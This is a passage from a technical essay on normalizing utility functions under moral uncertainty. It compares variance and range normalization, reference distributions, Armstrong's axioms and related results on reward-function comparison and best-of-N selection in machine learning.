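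### Do real agents meet the theorem's assumptions?

The theorem makes several assumptions about the background scores and about the decisions the agent may face:

- **Smoothness:** The background scores have a smooth probability distribution, with no single value that has a positive probability.
- **Boundedness:** The chance that a sliver changes the decision, divided by the size of the sliver, stays below a limit that may differ between decisions but has a finite average.
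- **Symmetry:** Relabeling the options leaves the probabilities of the background scores unchanged.
- **Open-endedness:** Almost every combination of background scores has a positive probability density.
- **Independence:** Whether one option is available is unrelated to which others are.

The proof also assumes that the number of options in a decision is unrelated to which options they are. This does not strictly follow from independence, but it is nearly true if there are many options and each is rarely available.

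Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the symmetry, open-endedness and independence assumptions as forms of ignorance, like the assumption in voting theory that all ways of voting are equally likely. An agent that knows its own hypotheses is not ignorant in this way. Suppose it has only two, the normalized Bipolar and Top-Heavy hypotheses, and that the one terrible option on Top-Heavy is a permitted option on Bipolar. The ten options form 45 pairs:

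| Which hypothesis has a preference | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only Bipolar | 20 |
| Only Top-Heavy | 4 |
| Both, and they disagree | 5 |
| Neither | 16 |

If the agent starts with full credence in Top-Heavy and moves even a tiny amount to Bipolar, Bipolar determines the choice in the 20 pairs on which Top-Heavy is indifferent. Further credence makes no difference until it reaches 62.5%, where Bipolar's stake of 2, weighted by credence, overtakes Top-Heavy's weighted stake of 3.33. Bipolar then also determines the choice in all five disputed pairs. A small increase in credence therefore has a large effect at these two thresholds and none elsewhere. The smoothness, symmetry and open-endedness assumptions all fail.

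With 50% credence in each hypothesis, Top-Heavy determines the choice in the five pairs where the hypotheses disagree, and Bipolar determines it in its 20 pairs. Compared with tossing a coin for every pair, each hypothesis gains 15 standard deviations in total. The gains are equal only because of how the hypotheses happen to line up. If Top-Heavy's terrible option is instead forbidden on Bipolar, the two never disagree. Bipolar then gains 25 standard deviations and Top-Heavy still gains 15, although their variances have not changed.

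Independence is also doubtful, because options become available in groups. Lying to protect one's family, for example, is an option only when someone threatens them. If a hypothesis values the options in one decision at 0 and 1, and those in another at 100 and 101, the standard deviation across all four is 50, so normalization shrinks the stake in each decision from 1 to 0.02. Most of the variance comes from differences between options that the agent never has to choose between.

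The theorem thus supports equal variance most strongly when someone must choose a normalization rule before knowing which hypotheses an agent will have or what decisions it will face. For an agent that knows its hypotheses, equal variance does not guarantee equal influence. Voting power has the same limit, since it describes a voting system before anyone knows how the electorate will divide.

### Exaggeration and shared beliefs

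When a group normalizes and adds up the utility functions its members report, members may gain by distorting their preferences. Cotton-Barratt showed in 2013 that variance normalization removes this incentive if everyone shares the same beliefs about how probable the different outcomes are.

The reasoning behind the sliver of credence explains why. A report is more likely to change a decision between two options if the reported difference is large, and the voter benefits in proportion to the true difference. The expected benefit of a report is therefore proportional to the average, over pairs of options, of the reported difference times the true difference. Take a voter whose true utilities for three equally likely options are 10, 7 and 1. The voter could exaggerate by reporting 10, 10 and 1, as if the first two were equally good. Adding up the products over the three pairs gives:

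| | Honest report | Exaggerated report |
|---|---|---|
| Range normalization | 14 | 15 |
| Variance normalization | 33.7 | 31.8 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Exaggeration helps under range normalization but hurts under variance normalization, because raising the middle option to the top increases the variance of the report, so normalization shrinks all its differences. Among reports with the same variance, the honest one always gives the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman later derived variance voting in a related way, starting from a fixed voting budget.

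The AI researcher Abram Demski has passed on two warnings about this argument from Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory. One is that people do not share beliefs about which outcomes are likely, and that variance normalization encourages particularly bad strategic voting when they don't. Suppose the same voter is convinced that the third option has no chance, while the normalization still gives all three equal weight. An honest report puts the first two options 0.80 standard deviations apart. Reporting 1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for the third puts them 2.45 standard deviations apart, which roughly triples the voter's influence on the choice between them. It also ranks the third option above the second, although the voter much prefers the second. If many voters did this, an option that nobody wanted could win.

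Quinn also warns that honest voting is only a means, and that a voting method should be judged by how good its results are. That standard is hard to apply here, because adding up how good a result is for different people already requires a common scale. Demski did not follow all of Quinn's reasoning but came to think that range normalization is probably better in practice. When voters exaggerate under range normalization, they give each option either the top or the bottom score. This amounts to approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like, and Demski considers it a fairly good method. Demski left open whether some variant of variance normalization could reward honesty among people with different beliefs.

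The argument about exaggeration matters when the utility functions come from people with an interest in the result, for example when several users tell a shared system what they want. Exaggeration is hardly a concern for an agent that is merely uncertain about values, because its utility functions are hypotheses rather than reports from people who could gain by exaggerating.

### Philosophers who question the framework

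Other philosophers have questioned whether an agent needs to put complete, numerical theories on a common scale. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence* that some rival theories only rank options, while others also specify how large the differences are. If a theory only ranks A above B and B above C, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 represent it just as well as 10, 1 and 0. Variance normalization gives B a z-score of 0 in the first case and −0.59 in the second, so the agent's choice may depend on numbers that the theory does not supply.

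Tarsney considers three general responses and finds notable drawbacks in each. An agent could add structure to the theories that lack it, remove structure from those that have more, or combine theories in several stages.

Riedener (2019) argues in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* that comparisons between theories do not exist independently of uncertain agents. They result from ideal deliberation, guided by norms for forming beliefs, about what an agent ought to do given its uncertainty. If this is right, a proof that equal variance gives equal say settles how two theories compare only if ideal deliberation would lead the agent to accept equal say. Riedener also notes that variance normalization faces technical challenges before it is well-defined.

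*Normative uncertainty without theories* (Carr 2020) avoids comparing units of value across theories. It develops a version of expected utility theory for an agent who is uncertain how much value each option has, whatever value turns out to be. The principle of equal say does not apply to this decision rule, because the rule does not divide influence among theories.

### The reference distribution in each argument

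None of the three arguments for variance normalization determines the reference distribution. Each takes one as given, though in a different form:

- The geometric argument, in its basic version, gives every option equal weight. It works just as well with unequal weights if each squared difference is multiplied by the weight of its option. The nearest indifferent function then takes the weighted mean as its value, and the distance is exactly the weighted standard deviation.
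- In the voting-power theorem, the weight on a pair of options depends on how likely each is to be available.
- The argument about exaggeration uses the probabilities of outcomes that all the voters are supposed to share.

The choice of weights can make a large difference. In MacAskill's example, one hypothesis assigns utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the three options, while the other assigns 0, 90 and 100. With equal weights, one unit on the first hypothesis counts as much as ten on the second. If the third option gets a weight of 2% and the others 49% each, the standard deviations become about 1.4 and 45, and one unit on the first hypothesis counts as much as 32 on the second. Normalizing with either set of weights gives the hypotheses equal variance under those weights, so the principle of equal say doesn't determine which set to use.

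## What exactly is being measured: single choices, all choices, outcomes or policies

A reference distribution could cover the options in the decision at hand, the options in every decision the agent might face, outcomes or policies.

Narrow normalization rescales the hypotheses separately for each decision, using only the options available in that decision, as Lockhart's principle does. Broad normalization rescales them once, across all the decisions the agent might face. Both terms come from Amartya Sen.

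### Narrow normalization and cycles

With only two options, narrow normalization discards all information about stakes. Variance normalization puts two equally weighted options two standard deviations apart, and range normalization puts them one unit apart, whether the choice concerns a pinprick or a million lives. Every hypothesis that ranks one option above the other therefore gets the same stake, and the agent's choice depends only on how much credence favors each option.

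*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that this leads to cycles. The proof uses three hypotheses and three options:

| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The agent faces the options two at a time:

- **A or B:** B is better on R and T, which have 0.7 of the credence, so the agent picks B.
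- **B or C:** C is better on R and S, which also have 0.7, so the agent picks C.
- **C or A:** A is better on S and T, which have 0.6, so the agent picks A.

Broad normalization avoids the cycle. If the reference distribution gives all three options equal weight, the hypotheses have the same standard deviation, because each assigns the values 0, 1 and 2 in some order. The weighted sums are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so the agent ranks C first, B second and A third. The two methods disagree only about A and C. C leads by 2 under R, while A leads by 1 under S and T. Broad normalization weights these leads by credence, which gives 0.8 for C and 0.6 for A, so it favors C. The narrow method counts only the credences, not the size of the leads, which gives 0.4 for C and 0.6 for A, so it favors A.

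The narrow method is also sensitive to options that the agent rejects. When all three options are available, it picks C, as the broad method does. If B becomes unavailable, it switches to A, even though the agent would not have chosen B. This violates contraction consistency, the condition that removing unchosen options should leave the choice unchanged.

A traditional worry is that cyclical preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Someone could offer the agent B for A, then C for B, then a slightly worse version of A for C. The agent would accept each offer and end up with something worse than A on every hypothesis. *Moral Uncertainty* expresses doubt that such arguments succeed, citing the philosopher Arif Ahmed's work on why agents with cyclical preferences need not be exploited this way.

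MacAskill also offers a reason to expect violations of contraction consistency. Many people think it is better to cure a huge number of headaches than a large number of broken arms, and better to cure the broken arms than to cure one person of AIDS, but that no number of headaches outweighs the person with AIDS. They would choose to cure the broken arms when all three cures are available, but the headaches when curing AIDS is not an option. If moral claims can depend in this way on what else is available, the claims of rival hypotheses might too.

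### What broad normalization requires the agent to know

A broad method requires agents to know roughly where an option lies among all the options they might ever face, and they seldom know this. Someone deciding whether to break a promise can compare breaking it with keeping it, but can hardly say how many standard deviations apart the two options are when measured against everything a person could do.

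Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this drawback. They seek a criterion of what is correct under uncertainty about values, and leave open which rules people should try to follow in practice. Philosophers often separate these two questions, but anyone who has to make a decision must still at least estimate each hypothesis's standard deviation.

The inventors of variance voting have not agreed on an answer. MacAskill's thesis and his article with Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively favor broad normalization. *Moral Uncertainty*, which he wrote with Krister Bykvist and Ord, tentatively favors narrow normalization. Narrow methods are easier to use, and they help with hypotheses on which some options cannot be compared at all. Without narrow methods, even a little credence in such a hypothesis could leave the agent with no overall ranking of those options.

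The book also answers Sepielli's objection that narrow methods cannot represent a decision as having higher stakes on one theory than on another. It uses variance voting only for incomparable theories, so there is no difference in stakes between the theories for a narrow method to miss.

This answer covers comparisons between hypotheses. But each hypothesis also implies how its stakes differ from one decision to another, and narrow normalization discards this information. MacAskill's thesis rejects another voting method, the Borda rule, for theories with numerical utilities because the rule ignores information that those theories provide. The same reasoning favors broad normalization.

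"Broad" can mean either taking the variance within each decision and averaging across decisions, or taking the variance of all conceivable options pooled together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the first, with each decision weighted by how likely the agent is to face it. They reject pooling partly because, on many moral views, the value of an option depends on the alternatives. For example, rescuing one person may be right if nobody else can be saved, but wrong if the same effort would save two.

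The two definitions can give very different results. Consider again the agent who chooses, with equal probability, either between options worth 0 and 1 or between options worth 100 and 101. Normalizing by the pooled variance shrinks the stake of 1 in each decision to about 0.02. The average variance within a decision is 0.25, so dividing by its square root raises the stake to 2.

### Splitting one option into two

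Giving every available option equal weight looks neutral, but the result then depends on how one counts options. MacAskill's thesis illustrates this with a trolley case from the philosopher Graham Oddie. Sophie can do nothing, divert the trolley by flicking a switch, or push a large man onto the track to stop it. She has credence in three theories:

| | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | Flick, then push, then do nothing |
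| Simple Kantianism | 30% | Do nothing, then flick and push tied |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | Do nothing, then flick, then push |

These theories only rank the options, so MacAskill uses the Borda rule. On each theory, an option's score is the number of options below it minus the number above it, and the agent adds up these scores, weighted by credence. Doing nothing, for example, has two options above it on utilitarianism and two below it on each Kantian theory, so it scores 40 × (−2) + 30 × 2 + 30 × 2 = 40.

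Now suppose the switch can move left or right, with the same effect. If these count as separate options, the scores change:

| | One way to flick | Two ways to flick |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 |
| Flick | 50 | 50 each |
| Push | −90 | −160 |

Sophie should flick the switch if it can move only one way, but do nothing if it can move two ways. The second way of flicking it ranks below "do nothing" on the Kantian theories, which have 60% of the credence, and above it on utilitarianism, which has 40%, so adding it gives "do nothing" a net gain of 20 points. Flicking the switch gains nothing, because every theory ranks the two ways equally.

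MacAskill writes that this objection would be "devastating" if it succeeded. The remedy is to give each option a weight that represents its size, and to divide the weight whenever the option is divided. An option's Borda score is then the total weight of the options below it minus the total weight of those above it. If the three original options have a weight of ⅓ each and flicking is split into flicking left and flicking right, those two get ⅙ each. Doing nothing scores 13⅓ and flicking scores 16⅔, whether or not flicking is split.

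Variance voting needs the same repair. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example with two theories that start with equal variance:

| | A | B | C | D | Variance | Variance if D counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 54 | 59.2 |
| T2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 54 | 66.2 |

Counting D twice raises the variance of T2 more than that of T1, so normalization shrinks T2's stakes relative to T1's. An agent with 39% credence in T1 would choose D before the split and A after it. If the two copies of D instead share its weight of ¼, with ⅛ each, both variances stay at 54 and the agent still chooses D. Range normalization does not need this adjustment, because copying an option does not change the highest or lowest utility.

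Weighting the options prevents splitting one from changing the result, but the result still depends on the initial weights. In Sophie's case, flicking the switch beats doing nothing only if the weight on pushing the man is above 2/7, so she should flick the switch if that weight is ⅓ but do nothing if it is ¼. The dispute is then about how large each option is rather than how many there are, and MacAskill relies on our intuitive sense of size to judge this.

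### Outcomes include luck

The examples so far assume that each option has one certain result. When results depend on chance, utility can vary much more across outcomes than across the agent's options.

Suppose a farmer must decide whether to weed a field. On one hypothesis, only the harvest matters. Good weather, which has a probability of ½, adds 100 to the harvest, and weeding adds 2. On the other hypothesis, only wild plants matter, and leaving the weeds alone is better by 2 whatever the weather. The farmer cannot predict the weather. With equal weight on the two actions, the reference distribution could cover the four outcomes or the two policies, "weed" and "don't weed":

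| Reference distribution | Standard deviation, harvest | Standard deviation, wild plants | The farmer weeds if credence in the harvest is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 50.01 | 1 | above 98% |
| Policies | 1 | 1 | above 50% |

A policy's utility is its expected utility, which averages over everything the agent does not control, such as the weather. On the harvest hypothesis, weeding has an expected utility of 52 and not weeding has 50, so the variance over policies is 1. The variance over outcomes is 2,501, because it also includes the variance of 2,500 that the weather causes under a given policy. Normalizing by the variance over outcomes therefore shrinks the stakes of any hypothesis on which luck matters a lot, even if the agent can do nothing about the luck.

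Armstrong chose policies for *Intertheoretic utility comparison* because they are what the agent really controls. Policies also suit agents that make many decisions in a row. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the earlier philosophical work did not say what to take the variance of in that case.

### An irrelevant observation can change the choice

Measuring variance over policies has its own problem, because a policy can respond to details that don't matter on any hypothesis. Suppose two possible worlds, with probabilities *p* and *q*, are identical except that the light of a distant star is slightly redder in one. The agent faces the same decision in both. Let *V* be the variance of a hypothesis's utilities over the available actions.

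If the agent sees the star before acting, a policy must specify one action for the red world and one for the blue. With equal weight on all policies, these two actions vary independently. Their utilities, X and Y, each have variance *V*, and they contribute *p*X + *q*Y to the policy's expected utility. The variance of this contribution is

*p*²*V* + *q*²*V* = (*p*² + *q*²)*V*.

If we instead merge the worlds and ignore the star, a policy specifies a single action for both. It contributes (*p* + *q*)X, with a variance of

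(*p* + *q*)²*V* = (*p*² + *q*² + 2*pq*)*V*.

When *p* and *q* are both ½, seeing the star halves the variance. The range stays the same, because the best policy takes the best action in both worlds and the worst policy takes the worst action in both.

A change in variance affects decisions only if it is larger for some hypotheses than for others. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two jobs the agent will get, and each job involves one choice between two actions. In job 1, action *a* is better than action *b* by 2 on hypothesis H1, and worse by 2 on hypothesis H2. In job 2, the actions are equally good on H1 and differ by 4 on H2. The agent has a credence of ⅓ in H1 and ⅔ in H2. The star is visible only in job 2, where red and blue are equally likely:

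| | Standard deviation, H1 | Standard deviation, H2 | Weighted stake for *a* | Weighted stake for *b* | Choice in job 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ignored | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.19 | *a* |
| Star included | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.54 | *b* |

Including a star's color in the description of job 2 changes what the agent does in job 1, where the star isn't visible. Armstrong calls this kind of failure "a big worry". It would make it unsafe to leave irrelevant details out of a model, such as the color of the ink in a proposal or the height of the next animal the agent sees.

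The problem comes from squaring probabilities, so the averaged form of broad normalization avoids it. Averaging the variance within each decision gives *pV* + *qV* for the two worlds, which equals (*p* + *q*)*V* for the merged one. On H2, the average variance is 2.5 with or without the star.

Unequal weights on policies can also help. Armstrong suggests that the weights might depend on a policy's complexity, and a policy that responds to the star is more complex than one that ignores it. If the actions in the two worlds have correlation *r* across the weighted policies, the variance is (*p*² + *q*² + 2*pqr*)*V*. Equal weights make *r* zero. As more weight goes to policies that ignore the star, *r* approaches 1 and the variance approaches that of the merged world.

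### Armstrong's axioms

Armstrong tested five normalization methods against a list of axioms. All five satisfy the basic ones. For example, they all rescale each hypothesis separately, and small changes in credence never make the combined utility function jump. They differ on four others:

- **Utility reflection:** Reversing the sign of every utility leaves the scale of a hypothesis unchanged.
- **Cloning indifference:** If two policies are equally good as each other on every hypothesis, removing one of them changes nothing.
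- **Weak irrelevance:** If the agent will make one of exactly two observations, and the difference between them is irrelevant on every hypothesis, ruling one out changes nothing.
- **Strong irrelevance:** The same holds when at least one other observation is also possible.

| Method | Utility reflection | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
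| Max-mean | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Range normalization, which Armstrong calls the "dumbest" of the methods, is the only one that satisfies all four. Variance normalization satisfies weak irrelevance because, with only two observations, every hypothesis's variance shrinks by the same factor, *p*² + *q*², so their relative scales stay the same. It violates strong irrelevance in the example with two jobs, since getting job 1 is a third possible observation.

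Mean absolute difference fails even the weak axiom, because how much it shrinks depends on the shape of the hypothesis. With two equally likely observations, it falls by 25% on the ten-option Bipolar hypothesis and by only 9% on Top-Heavy.

Cloning indifference concerns the splitting problem, applied to policies. Armstrong concedes that ignoring this axiom is more reasonable if there is a measure on the policies, since clones can then share a weight. Variance normalization's violation of the axiom is therefore less serious than it appears in the table. Its violation of strong irrelevance is harder to dismiss, because weights prevent the violation only if they favor policies that ignore irrelevant details.

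### Should the labels of policies matter?

Under symmetry, one of the basic axioms, relabeling the policies should make no difference. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, uses relabeling to argue that some hypotheses can be compared without further assumptions about units. The hypotheses R and S from the cycle proof both assign the values 0, 1 and 2, but in different orders. Being unsure between them is like knowing that three prizes are worth 0, 1 and 2 but not knowing which option leads to which prize. This is ordinary uncertainty about facts, so the agent should take the credence-weighted sum of R and S.

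Cotton-Barratt suspected that matching the options of one hypothesis to those of the other introduced a hidden assumption into the argument. Armstrong replied that every other matching gives the same recommendation. In any case, the argument cannot help us choose between variance and range, because it covers only hypotheses with the same set of values, and with equal weights all five methods put those on the same scale.

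A commenter on Armstrong's axioms objected to symmetry because policies have an internal structure that arbitrary relabeling destroys. "Weed if the star is red, otherwise don't" shares one part with "always weed" and the other with "never weed", but under symmetry the three are interchangeable. The commenter preferred to keep independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options should not depend on what else is available. Armstrong had given up this principle because it conflicts with symmetry. Without symmetry, there is less reason to give every policy equal weight.

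The commenter raised a related worry about outcomes, which differ in how achievable they are. One could rig the result against a hypothesis by adding impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad according to it. This would increase the spread of its utilities, so normalization would shrink its stakes in every real decision. But the commenter also saw a case for including such outcomes, because an agent that does not yet know what it can achieve may want a way of combining its hypotheses that won't change when it finds out.

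## How the reference distribution decides which hypothesis wins

In a choice between two options, P and Q, each hypothesis affects the result through a single number. If hypothesis *i* has credence pᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and P is better than Q by a stake of tᵢ on that hypothesis, then variance voting adds

pᵢtᵢ/σᵢ

to P's lead over Q. We can call this number the force of the hypothesis. It is negative if the hypothesis favors Q, and the agent chooses P if the forces add up to more than zero.

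Suppose hypothesis 1 favors P by a stake of t₁ and hypothesis 2 favors Q by a stake of t₂. The agent then chooses P if

p₁t₁/(p₂t₂) > σ₁/σ₂.

The left side contains only credences and stakes. The reference distribution enters only on the right, as a ratio of standard deviations.

### Welfare against promises

Consider two hypotheses with equal credence. One counts units of welfare and the other counts promises kept. Option P produces 10 more units of welfare than Q, and Q keeps one more promise than P. In the reference distribution, the number of promises kept is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and the stake of one promise has a force of 1/0.5 = 2. (The table leaves out the credences, which are equal and cancel.) The force of the welfare hypothesis depends on which welfare levels the reference distribution includes, here with equal weight on each:

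| Welfare levels | What they might represent | Standard deviation | Force of welfare | Force of promises | Choice | Credence in welfare needed for P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | Training data | 1 | 10 | 2 | P | 17% |
| 0, 2, 10 | Reachable states | 4.32 | 2.31 | 2 | P | 46% |
| 0, 2, 10, 30 | Reachable states after the agent gains a new capability | 11.9 | 0.84 | 2 | Q | 70% |
| 0, 2, 10, 1,000 | All conceivable states | 431 | 0.023 | 2 | Q | 99% |

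P, Q and the credences are the same in every row. The choice flips when the standard deviation of welfare passes 5. In the third row, the welfare hypothesis loses because the agent has become able to raise welfare to 30, even though no option in this decision does so. In the last row, replacing 1,000 with 10,000 would cut the welfare hypothesis's weight by another factor of ten.

A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* described a similar reversal for an agent that is unsure how many lives the universe can support. Suppose, for example, that the agent can promote population growth or help people who already exist. On total utilitarianism, growth is better by 1,000,000 units if the universe is large (probability 1%) and by 100 units if it is small, so the expected stake is 10,099. On a rival hypothesis, helping existing people is better by 1 unit in either case. If the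 agent normalizes over these two policies before it knows the size of the universe, each hypothesis has a force of 2, again leaving out credences.

If it then learns that the universe is large and keeps the old scale, the force of total utilitarianism rises to 198. If it learns that the universe is small, the force drops to 0.02. Normalizing again after the discovery would return the force to 2 in both cases. In reply, Armstrong tentatively suggested normalizing separately for each possible size, which gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

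### How much a change of weights can matter

When two reference distributions are similar, the results must be similar too. Suppose the weights they give to any state never differ by more than a factor of K. Let m be the old weights, m′ the new ones, and μ the old mean of a utility function u. The mean is the point from which the average squared distance is smallest, so measuring the new variance from the old mean can only overstate it:

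new variance ≤ Σ m′(x)(u(x) − μ)² ≤ K Σ m(x)(u(x) − μ)² = K × old variance.

The same argument with the distributions swapped shows that the old variance is at most K times the new one. Each standard deviation therefore rises or falls by a factor of at most √K. In the worst case, one hypothesis's rises by that factor while the other's falls by it, so their relative force changes by a factor of at most K.

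For example, suppose we change the weights on welfare levels 0, 2 and 10 from ⅓ each to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio of the two forces was 2.31/2, or 1.16. Since no weight changes by more than a factor of 5/3, the new ratio must lie between 0.69 and 1.93. It is 1.32.

Some pairs of hypotheses come close to the limit. Suppose utility depends only on whether state x occurs under one hypothesis, and only on whether state y occurs under the other, and each state has a weight of 1%. If the weight on x rises to 4% and the weight on y falls to 0.25%, then K is 4 and the relative force changes by a factor of 3.92.

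If one distribution includes a state that the other leaves out, no finite K exists, so there is no bound. The swings in the table can be so large because each row adds or removes a welfare level, and that level could have been any number.

A similar factor appears in machine learning, where the counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which scores each step an agent takes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC for checking whether a learned reward function matches the intended one. EPIC correlates the two over a "coverage distribution" of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. *STARC* (2023) rewrites this calculation in a form close to variance normalization. After removing differences that cannot affect the best policy, EPIC divides each reward function by its root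 mean square over the coverage distribution. The root mean square equals the standard deviation when the mean is zero.

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on how much an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward function. The bound is proportional to the EPIC distance times a factor K, which measures how far the coverage distribution underweights the transitions that the optimal policies produce. With 100 states and 4 actions, a uniform distribution over all 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state guarantees only that K is at most 40,000. If each action in each state has just one possible result, only 400 transitions can occur, and spreading the weight evenly over those guarantees that K is at most 400. If the distribution omits a transition that one of the policies produces, the theorem gives no bound.

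However, broad coverage can introduce errors. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. A standard deviation computed over the same states would include the same errors.

Gleave and colleagues got similar EPIC distances from a range of coverage distributions in their experiments. This gives little reason to expect variance voting to be similarly robust, because EPIC depends on the correlation between two functions, which can stay the same while their relative spread changes. If welfare and promises are uncorrelated, the correlation is zero in every row of the table, yet the ratio of their standard deviations rises from 2 to 863.

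### Rare and excluded states

Normalization limits how extreme a state can be, but the limit depends on the state's weight in the reference distribution. Suppose a state with weight m lies at a distance d from the mean. The other states have a combined weight of 1 − m and must balance it, so their average lies md/(1 − m) on the other side of the mean. The variance is therefore at least

md² + (1 − m) × [md/(1 − m)]² = md²/(1 − m),

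and dividing d by the standard deviation gives at most

√[(1 − m)/m].

The state reaches this limit if all the other states have the same utility. This happens on the ten-option Top-Heavy hypothesis, where the one terrible option lies exactly 3 standard deviations below the mean. A state with weight ½ can lie at most 1 standard deviation from the mean. The limit is about 10 standard deviations for a weight of 1%, about 100 for one in 10,000, and about 1,000 for one in a million.

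A hypothesis with 1% credence and a stake of 100 standard deviations outweighs an opposing hypothesis with 99% credence and a stake of one standard deviation, because credence times stake is 1 for the first and 0.99 for the second.

States outside the reference distribution have a weight of zero, so there is no limit to how many standard deviations from the mean they can lie. In the first row of the table, the training data contain only welfare levels 0 and 2. If Q leaves welfare at 0 and P raises it to 10, P's result lies 9 standard deviations above the mean. If P could raise welfare to 1,000, its result would lie 999 standard deviations above the mean.

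If the reference distribution leaves out extreme states, a hypothesis keeps its ordinary stakes but can outweigh all the others whenever an extreme state becomes possible.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving an extra dollar the same value on every hypothesis, so that distant possibilities could be ignored. Armstrong replied that this method depends only on a utility function's local properties, so two very similar functions could get very different weights. A hypothesis on which money hardly matters would also have to be scaled up enormously.

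The commenter then noticed another flaw. Suppose a hypothesis values the money spent on its goals logarithmically, so that an extra dollar is worth 1/x when the agent already spends x dollars. To give that dollar a fixed value, the agent multiplies the hypothesis's utilities by x. If spending falls from $100 to $50, the hypothesis loses half its weight. The agent then cuts spending further, and this continues until it spends nothing.

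### What a sample can miss

An agent usually cannot list every state or policy, so it has to estimate standard deviations from a sample. Another comment on Armstrong's post cited being easy to estimate by sampling as an advantage of variance. Variance is easy to estimate this way when no rare state matters much.

Suppose a hypothesis has a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary states, but one further state has a utility of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 10,000. This state raises the standard deviation to about 10, since it would produce 1,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 10 on its own. A sample of 1,000 states almost never gives an estimate close to that. About 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), the sample misses the state, so the estimate is about 1 and the hypothesis gets ten times the force it should have. About 9% of the time, the state turns up once and makes up a thousandth of the sample instead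 of a ten-thousandth, so the estimate is about 32 and the hypothesis gets less than a third of the force it should have.

It takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the state at least once, and about 250,000 to reduce the typical error in the standard deviation to 10%. Nothing in a sample that misses the state indicates that the estimate is wrong.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If two reward models differ only on the top fraction δ of answers, their expected results differ by at most Nδ times the range of true quality. A flaw in the top 0.01% is therefore practically undetectable until N approaches 10,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that no test on a finite pool of answers can guarantee that results will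 keep improving once N exceeds the size of the pool.

An assumption about the shape of the distribution can make up for missing data. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) predicts the highest reward in a large sample from a much smaller one by assuming that the upper tail follows a normal curve, an assumption it bases on histograms of 5,000 rewards each. The same approach could help estimate a standard deviation if extreme utilities continue the pattern of ordinary ones. It would fail for the state worth 1,000, because the ordinary states provide no evidence that such a state exists.

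### Equal variance under strong optimization

Even with exact standard deviations, equal variance does not mean that hypotheses have equal amounts to gain from a search. Suppose an agent searches through many options, and each option's utility is an independent draw from the reference distribution. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the best option lies on average:

| Distribution of utilities | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
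|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Exponential | 4.2 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Square of an exponential variable | 5.9 | 21.3 | 46.2 |

A coin flip has only two values, so searching longer cannot improve on the better one. The other distributions have increasingly thick upper tails, and a longer search raises the expected maximum more when the tail is thicker. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this growth with a parameter θ, which is 2 for normal tails, 1 for exponential tails and ½ for the last row. The expected maximum of n draws grows roughly like (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 100 to 10,000 draws doubles log n, which multiplies the expected maximum by roughly 1.4 for normal tails, 2 for exponential tails and 4 for the last row.

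Suppose an agent has equal credence in an exponential hypothesis and a coin-flip hypothesis, with unrelated utilities, and uses variance voting to choose among 10,000 options. On average, its choice is worth 8.46 standard deviations on the exponential hypothesis, which is 96% of the maximum, and 0.76 standard deviations on the coin-flip hypothesis, which is 76% of the maximum.

The direction of the tail also matters, because a search for the best option reaches only the upper tail. Reflecting the exponential distribution so that its long tail points downward leaves its variance, and therefore its normalization, unchanged, but the best of 10,000 draws then lies only 1 standard deviation above the mean.

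Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze a similar contest between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed within each group, with a higher mean for correct answers but a larger standard deviation for incorrect ones. Picking the highest-scoring answer then works better at first and worse later, because means dominate in small samples and spreads dominate in large ones. The best incorrect answer catches up at a sample size of about

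exp[(difference in means)²/(2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the reversal happens at about 7 answers. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, it takes about 270,000. Equalizing the standard deviations would prevent the reversal here, but only because both distributions are normal. When the shapes differ, the hypothesis with the thicker upper tail wins once there are enough answers, even if the variances are equal.

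### When the utilities contain errors

If an agent learns a utility function from data, its estimate is the true utility plus an error, and a thick tail in the estimate may come from the error. Normalization divides both the true utility and the error by the same standard deviation, so it cannot make the error's tail thinner relative to the true utility's.

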